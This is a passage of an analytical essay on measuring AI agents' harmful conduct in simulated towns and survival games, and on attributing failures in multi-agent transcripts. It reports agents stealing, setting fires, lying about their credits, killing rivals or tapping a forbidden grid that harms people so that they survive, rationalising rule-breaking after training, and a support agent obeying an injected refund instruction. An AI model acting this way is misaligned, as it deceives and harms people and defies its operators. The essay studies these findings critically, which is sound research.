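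Some crimes could nevertheless have caused deaths. An agent that loses all its credits to a thief can't recharge, and if it dies two days later, the log shows a death from lack of energy with no attacker. Arson can have the same effect, because a fire closes a building for four hours and agents can recharge only at home. A Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, counts more than 100 assaults and six arsons in the Grok world, plus thefts. If the total was 183, there were at most 76 thefts. These thefts matter far more than the assaults for working out which agents deprived others of energy.

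The count also treats retaliation like aggression. Akkil and colleagues print part of the log from the Grok world's first day:

| Time | Act | Counts as a crime? | Had the target already acted against this agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:25 | Blackbox punches Anchor | Yes | Not in the log shown |
| 18:25 | Anchor punches Blackbox | Yes | Yes |
| 19:33 | Flora threatens Anchor | No | No |
| 19:38 | Flora steals from Anchor | Yes | No |
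| 19:38 | Anchor threatens Flora | No | Yes |

Each agent has one recorded crime, although Anchor's was a response to a punch from Blackbox. That punch may also have been a response to something, since Blackbox told Anchor to "pay for that".

A count of three forbidden commands also misses harm that agents do by talking. Claude's world had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 messages, agents asked others for help and claimed to have no credits when the town's ledger showed that they had some. These messages came from only a few episodes, and the same lie sent to five agents counts five times. But an agent that gives credits in response to such a lie loses them just as it would in a theft.

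### Did agents change in mixed company?

Emergence AI says that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft when they lived with other models, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three acts by one Claude agent, Kade. Another agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent in the mixed world committed no crimes.

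Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude world and 4,122 in the mixed one. If its three crimes were equally likely to occur at any action, chance alone would put all three in the mixed world about a third of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude world committed no crimes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Kade's three crimes were all part of one quarrel, so they are weak evidence of a general change.

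Even if the difference is real, Kade may not have learned anything from its neighbours, because the same policy can produce no thefts in a peaceful town and a few in a violent one. Nobody in the Claude world set fire to Kade's home, so we don't know what Kade would have done there if someone had.

The Grok agents' violation rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 4.6% in their own world to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the influence of less violent neighbours, but the rate in the Grok world covers all ten jobs and the rate in the mixed world covers only three. In the mixed world, Gemini ran Anchor and Flora, two of the agents in the Grok world's first quarrel. A fairer comparison would use the same three jobs in both worlds.

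To test whether neighbours change an agent's conduct, researchers could put one Claude agent in the same job in many copies of the town and choose its neighbours' models at random. In half of the copies, a scripted character would burn down the agent's home. If the agent steals equally often after a fire whichever models its neighbours run on, it is responding to the fire. To test for a lasting change, researchers could then move the agent to a peaceful town, keeping its memories in some runs and erasing them in others. If it learned unsafe norms from its neighbours, it should commit more crimes in the runs where it keeps its memories.

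### Killing by vote

Emergence AI released a second simulation, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. Barkley reports that the researchers ran seven identical worlds for 16 days while introducing shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their own.

Under the rules of the first Emergence World, seven of the town's ten agents could vote to remove another, ending its life, without adding to the crime count, although a single punch would add one. The removal also has no attacker, because an administrative program carries out the decision.

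Assigning responsibility for such a death requires a record of who first made the false claim, who repeated it, how each agent voted and what each could have checked. An agent that invented the accusation bears a very different responsibility from one that believed it, even if both cast the same vote. A voter who could easily have checked the claim is also more blameworthy than one who had no way to check it. Barkley reports the company's own findings and doesn't include these details.

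The order of the votes is a poor guide to responsibility. In the first simulation, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. A last-hit rule, which attributes a death to whoever struck the final blow, would count Mira as its own killer, even though the motion also needed the earlier votes to pass.

### Two simpler experiments

In a simulated town with 120 tools and two weeks of history, any one act has too many possible explanations. Two studies from 2025 used much simpler worlds, where it is easier to see the agents' options.

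In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid, where they use up energy and die when it runs out. In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no source of energy. Staying still uses one unit per step. An agent can share its energy or kill the other and take its remaining energy, which would keep the killer alive for up to 20 more steps. The prompt describes these options without telling the agent to survive.

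| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The last column is for the original prompt. The four other models never attacked under either prompt.

Both agents have the same opportunity and the same need, so these rates are easier to compare than the totals from Emergence World. The samples, however, appear to be tiny. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, and the reported averages and spreads also fit six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of them, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. The apparent effect of adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" could also be luck, since with so few trials a difference at least that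 large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence might also have evoked fair play, and the results fit both explanations. Even this small world doesn't rule out provocation, since one agent justified its attack by saying that the other had attacked first.

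In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether agents would harm humans to get energy. Four copies of the same model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of energy per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give one another energy, or tap a forbidden power grid for 10 units. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that tapping it harmed people. The researchers ran 570 simulations with 11 models and three levels of resources.

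At the lowest level, all four agents can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. At the other two levels, they start with enough energy to last all 13 turns, so they don't need the grid. This makes it possible to distinguish desperation from a willingness to do harm.

Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it an average of 31.3 times per run when resources were scarce and 19.7 times when they were plentiful. Those are about 60% and 38% of the maximum, since four agents over 13 turns have at most 52 agent-turns. Scarcity made Qwen's conduct worse but doesn't excuse most of it, because even in the scarce condition each agent took about 78 units on average and needed only 13 to survive the run.

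This study measures harmful choices better than it measures harm. The simulation contains no humans and logs only the taps, so the tenth tap counts the same as the first whether or not a hospital would still have had power. The rate also depends heavily on what else the agent reads. Adding messages that described guilt after each tap lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate under scarcity from 69% to 15%. Both studies describe models available in 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

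### Asking a judge model what the agent meant

A command or a count doesn't show whether an agent meant to kill. Language-model agents often write down their reasoning before they act, so researchers can have another model read it and classify the act. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether AI agents in a test leaked documents, blackmailed someone or committed murder. They found two murders in 1,676 samples. If one was a misunderstanding, the reported murder rate is twice the true rate.

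For B's strike in the running example, a judge could choose among four verdicts:

| What B wrote before striking | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It wanted the victim dead, or needed the death to get something else | Intended death |
| It expected the victim might die but was aiming at something else | Accepted the risk |
| It took the victim for a training dummy, or misunderstood the command | Misunderstanding |
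| Nothing that settles the question | Unclear |

An agent in Masumori and Ikegami's study apologised to its target, explained that it needed energy to survive, and attacked. The judge should classify the death as intended, despite the apology, because the agent could take the energy only by killing.

The instructions should also keep the judge from guessing when information is missing. When Khursheed and colleagues had a model classify the reasons their AI gave for its preferences, they told the judge to use only the stated answer, not to infer hidden reasoning, and to explain its classification briefly. They also included an "other" category so the judge didn't have to force unclear answers into one of the main categories.

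An agent's stated reasons may be excuses. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to follow a set of rules, including one against helping with serious harm, and then rewarded them for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. In 92% of the harmful answers after this training, the models' reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same rewards. A judge that accepts every claimed misunderstanding would excuse models that had learned to rationalise. The judge should therefore also see what the agent observed, and should reject a claimed misunderstanding that those observations plainly contradict.

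Researchers should also check a classifier's labels against the event logs. In Emergence World, the classifier flagged 28 acts of deception in the mixed world, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only 12 from the logs. In the Gemini world, it labeled one agent's complaint about theft and arson a fabrication, although both crimes had happened.

### Measures that allow for circumstances

A better measure of conduct would compare an agent's harmful acts with its chances to commit them. An agent that is alone can't punch anyone, and a thief gains nothing from a victim with no credits. Call a turn a chance if at least one harmful command would have worked. We can then divide the chances into those with and without a recent provocation:

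- unprovoked rate = unprovoked attacks / chances without provocation
- provoked rate = retaliatory attacks / chances after provocation.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 chances to attack someone in a peaceful town and never does. In a violent town, it also has 1,000 chances, 100 of them after someone has attacked it, and it retaliates three times. Its overall rate of attack rises from 0 to 0.3%, but this doesn't show that the agent has changed. It made no unprovoked attacks in either town, and we can't compare its 3% rate of retaliation with its behavior in the peaceful town, where nobody provoked it. To show a change, we would need to compare its responses to similar provocations.

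Researchers have to decide what counts as provocation and how long afterward a violent response still counts as provoked. Kade's case would be classified differently if only attacks on the agent's body counted as provocation, or if the period ended after an hour. Researchers should set these rules before the run and report the results for more than one period, because a short period causes delayed revenge to be counted as unprovoked aggression.

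Agents also influence how many chances they get to attack. One that follows potential victims around may have a low attack rate per chance and still do a lot of damage, so attacks per agent-day are worth reporting as well. Each measure should come with figures for individual agents and the range over repeated runs.

To measure the harm itself, researchers need to know how many credits or how much health each victim lost, and they need some way to include deaths that follow later. For a theft, they could save the state of the town just before it happens and run the simulation from there many times, allowing the theft in half of the runs and blocking it in the rest. Comparing the starvation rates in the two halves gives a lower bound on the probability of necessity, as comparing death rates did for the village thefts.

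## Can the responsible agent be identified from a transcript?

Investigators can rerun a theft only if someone saved the simulation, and often they have just a transcript. Suppose language models acting as a planner, a web researcher, a writer and a checker work together on a question and give the wrong answer. The developer has a log of what they wrote and wants to know which one to fix. Researchers call this problem failure attribution.

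These studies concern failed tasks, not injuries. The agents share a goal, and there is usually a correct answer to check against, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well a judge would identify a killer. But the same difficulties arise with injuries: several agents may contribute to one outcome, the first visible sign of trouble may come long after its cause, and the log may omit what each agent knew.

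### The decisive error

Most of this work builds on a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z equal 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace a mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, and let the later ones change. If Z becomes 0, the mistake is a decisive error. A run may contain several, so the definition picks the earliest:

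t* = min{t : correcting step t makes Z = 0}.

The responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among causes. In the running example, if waiting is the correct action, A's and B's strikes are both decisive and C's is not. A struck before B, so A alone is responsible. Under a last-hit rule, B would be responsible instead. If all three strike for 100 points, there is no decisive error, because correcting any single strike doesn't save the victim.

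The result also depends on what the other agents do after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that once C held back, A and B would too. The victim would then live, so C would be responsible for a death it could not have prevented. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) let the later steps unfold in response to the correction, which makes A the responsible agent.

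### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues used their definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems. In 126 of the failures, an algorithm had assembled a new team for the task. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents. The tasks are practical questions that may require searching the web or reading files.

Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, taking about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. They judged what a correction would have changed by reading the logs, without rerunning the systems.

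The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to find the same agents and steps. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of team and over runs with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
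|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, achieved by different methods. The step result is less than three percentage points better than guessing. Agents are easier to identify partly because each may act many times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

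The judges were better at finding the overall pattern in the Magentic-One failures than at diagnosing individual ones. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors. So a judge that is too unreliable to identify the responsible agent in a single case may still help a developer choose which agent to improve.

### Accuracy by October 2026

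Newer methods do much better on Who&When. *AgenTracer* trains a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs and inserting errors. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduces CHIEF, which turns the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the wrong answer and traces back through the information each step used. It then works forward to find where errors arose, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat the same attempt without progress. These searches produce at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Their comparison covers judges that don't know the correct answer.

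| Method | Fixed team: agent | Fixed team: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| AgenTracer | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The overall improvement is large, but it is uncertain which method is best. EMFA found the error in two more of the fixed team's 58 failures than CHIEF did. EMFA also performed best with GPT-4o. With three newer models, its step accuracy was 25% to 29% for the fixed team and about 40% for the assembled teams, so its prompts may suit GPT-4o in particular.

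Finding the step that caused a failure is much harder in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. Five existing methods, all using the same language model, found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When failures, but in only 2.8% to 13.2% of the longer ones. The tasks differ too, so length may not explain the whole drop.

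The researchers' own method found the step in 24.1% of the long runs and the responsible role in 51.1%. It compares each suspicious action with the instruction that came before it. If the instruction already contained the error and the agent followed it faithfully, the method attributes the error to the instruction. By this reasoning, commander D's order would be the root of B's strike. The 51.1% is only 10.8 percentage points better than the 40.3% that would result from always naming the role most often responsible in each source of tasks.

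People also disagree about these cases. When two annotators independently labelled the same long run, they chose the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a judge's answer may differ from the final label and still be reasonable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by accepting several failure-inducing steps and scoring the reasons given for each.

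Researchers can avoid the cost of human labels by inserting an error at a known step. Who&When Pro has 12,326 failures of this kind, but a method that scores well on them may not do as well on mistakes that agents make on their own. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the data that help reveal the answers. On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier that read only one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so the overall result depends on the proportion of each.

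### An invented fact and a missed check

Suppose the researcher agent invents a company's founding date at step 3, and the writer uses it at step 4. At step 5, a checker whose job is to verify every fact approves the draft, and the team gives a wrong answer. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have led to a correct answer, so both contain decisive errors. Under the earliest-error rule, the researcher is responsible.

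Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a similar case to explain a different rule. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. The team could still have recovered from the invented date because a checker had the job of catching it. Failure became inevitable only when the checker missed it, so the checker is responsible.

Suppose the researcher invents a date in 40 runs out of 100 and the checker catches half of them, leaving 20 failures. The earliest-error rule assigns all 20 to the researcher, and the missed-check rule assigns all 20 to the checker. The Shapley value would split each failure equally between them, since each failure required both mistakes.

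The earliest-error rule is useful for stopping mistakes at their source. But it would never assign responsibility to a checker that approved everything, as long as another agent had made the original mistake. The missed-check rule is better for testing safeguards, because one improved checker can catch mistakes from many agents. Once a team has a checker, however, this rule would never assign responsibility for a failure to the researcher, even if the researcher invented a date in every run.

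Chen and colleagues go further in their formal definition than in their example, treating failure as inevitable once every feasible continuation fails. In the running example, the victim's survival was possible until B struck, so this definition makes B responsible, whereas the two readings of the earliest-error rule gave C and A. In a team of language models, though, the last agent could always happen to write the correct answer, so applying the definition literally would nearly always identify the final step as the decisive one. Asking whose role it was to catch the mistake avoids this problem but requires a record of each agent's duties.

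A judge that always found the invented date would score 100% on such cases under one rule and 0% under the other. Scores on Who&When and on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, therefore can't be compared directly. The simplest remedy is to label both the original mistake and the missed check, and report accuracy for each. Even two scores on TraceElephant may not be comparable, because *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the benchmark's failures but discards the record of what each agent saw, to match the format of Who&When.

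### What the transcript leaves out

Who&When records what agents wrote, but not everything they received. If a writer agent fails to meet a requirement, its output doesn't show whether anyone passed the requirement on to it. Delegation logs that omit orders have the same problem. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone.

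TraceElephant contains 220 failures from three systems, with the instructions, messages and other context that each agent received and a description of how each system was set up. To measure how much this information helps, Chen and colleagues tested a judge with all of it, then with parts removed. The judge could search the record and had the correct answer to the task.

| Record | Correct agent | Correct step |
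|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the set-up | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full records raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which the paper reports as a 76% relative improvement. The agents' inputs helped more than the description of the set-up, and both helped more with finding the step than with finding the agent.

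Judging an agent fairly also requires its inputs. *CoLFA* (2026) instructs its judge to assess each action by the information available at that step, even though the judge can see how the run ended. Without the inputs, the judge has to infer that information from earlier messages.

TraceElephant also lets investigators rerun the systems. When the judge could use reruns to test possible explanations, average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it identified the faulty step in six more of the 220 failures. This may understate the value of rerunning, because answers were scored against expert labels, so if a rerun correctly showed that a label was wrong, the judge's answer would have counted as an error.

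### Rerunning one step

A judge that only reads the log has to predict what a correction would have changed. Even in EMFA's last stage, which Liao and colleagues call counterfactual verification, the model makes this prediction without anyone running the corrected version.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of replays as well. Changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination, so different replays may point to different culprits. Instead of replaying the run, a judge reads the log and proposes an agent and a step. Several evaluators reconsider the proposal, and a vote weighted by their confidence gives a combined answer, which the researchers use to train the judge. But evaluators that read the same incomplete log can all make the same mistake. Another way to deal with unstable replays is to run many of them and report how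 often the outcome changes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) takes this approach. In its example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it, and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be like using a last-hit rule, because that step only carried out an earlier decision.

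To test a step, the program keeps everything before it and has the same model choose again under the same conditions. It lets the run continue to the end and repeats this many times. For a run that ended badly, the effect of step k is

1 − P(bad outcome | step k chosen again).

Unlike a replay with fixed noise, this also redraws every random choice after step k. Suppose the model gives the refund 60% of the time, whether or not the order was looked up.

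| Step chosen again | Runs that still end in a refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 0.4 |
| Decide to refund | 60% | 0.4 |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The first step seems to matter only because the program also redraws the decision that follows it. Shah therefore chooses the *latest* step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In this case, that step is the decision to refund.

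Oddly, in the case of the invented date, the rule holds a mediocre checker responsible but not a useless one. If the checker misses such errors half the time, rerunning its step corrects the error in half the runs, so the checker is the point of commitment. If it misses every error, rerunning its step never helps, and the point of commitment moves back to the researcher.

Resampling finds steps where the agent might have chosen differently, so it cannot find a mistake that the agent makes every time. B in the running example would always have struck, so resampling its action would have no effect, even though its strike was a but-for cause of the death. Shah's program also lets an investigator force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit what the agent had read, or switch to another model. These interventions are better tests of a consistently bad policy.

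The number of reruns can also change the answer. If a late step rescues 2% of runs, an investigator will probably miss the effect with 20 reruns but detect it with 1,000, which would move the point of commitment to that step. The investigator should decide beforehand how large an effect has to be to count.

### When two steps fail together

Testing steps separately can count the same harm twice. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. Resampling a failed run from the first step redraws both steps, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Resampling from the second step keeps the first error, so the failure rate falls to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although resampling both steps reduces the risk by only 0.91.

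Shah uses the Shapley value to divide this total. The program holds some steps at their original actions and redraws the rest. The risk of failure is 0.09 with neither step held, 0.3 with one held, and 1 with both held. Each step therefore adds 0.21 to the risk if it is held first and 0.70 if it is held second, for an average of 0.455.

Shah tested the program on artificial examples like this one, where he knew the right answer. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. The total was 0.909, compared with the true 0.91. In another three-step example, it correctly identified the middle step as the point of commitment.

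These tests show that the calculations work on very small models, but not that they find the right step in a long conversation. If investigators redraw an earlier message but keep a later one fixed, the later message could answer a question that is no longer in the conversation. Shah's demonstrations also use imitation tools, because repeating a run with real ones could issue real refunds. A simulated world avoids that problem if investigators can save and restore its state.

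### Removing an agent

Shah's method examines one run, whereas Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, measure each agent's contribution over many tasks, which is closer to judging its policy. They ran teams of four to six agents on planning, office work, web research and programming, and varied which agents could communicate with each other.

The direct test is to run the team without an agent. Asking a judge model to predict how the team would have done without it takes less compute. On PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft, the judge's predictions disagreed with the actual results in 30% to 52% of cases. Most errors were predictions of success for teams that failed.

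For teams with a central coordinator, all four judge models predicted success rates less accurately than a constant guess at the average would have. The judges still ranked the possible groups moderately well, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. A stronger model didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did.

Removing an agent can make it look vital even if it does its job badly, because a team may stop working without, for example, its coordinator. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried giving an agent a different model or better instructions while keeping its role. The test should match the change the developer plans to make. When Lu and colleagues improved the instructions of one agent per team, average success was 44.2% if they chose the agent by a removal test and 48.0% if they chose it by testing improved instructions directly.

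An investigator can save computation by changing one agent at a time and leaving the rest of the team alone. This *leave-one-out* test gives each agent's marginal contribution. It used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than the Shapley value and related methods. Its rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, depending on the kind of change.

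Leave-one-out worked best when one agent was clearly essential. On the office tasks, where two agents had the same role, its correlation with the Shapley ranking fell to between 0.10 and 0.50, because removing either agent made little difference when the other could do the work. The method fails for the same reason when three attackers each deal a lethal blow. Removing any one of them doesn't change the outcome, so none is held responsible. Before relying on leave-one-out, an investigator should also test removing pairs of agents that could replace each other.

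### The most accurate agent may not be the safest

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a team of language models that gives medical consultations. They replaced the model behind one role at a time and measured the effect on two sets of questions, one about diagnosis and one about medical ethics.

The two rankings were almost opposite. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from any single replacement. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 0.01 and the ethics score by 0.08.

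The researchers then replaced the models behind three roles that seemed to hurt the ethics score while adding little to accuracy. The ethics score rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy held steady. Removing three agents chosen by a removal test lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so the problem was the model in the role rather than the role itself.

The ethics score measures answers to exam questions, not harm to patients, and the results depend on which replacement model the researchers chose. But the results show why investigators need to choose which outcome to measure before ranking the agents. To find out which member of a combat team endangers bystanders, investigators would have to score the runs by injuries to bystanders, because scoring by victories could rank the most dangerous agent as the best.
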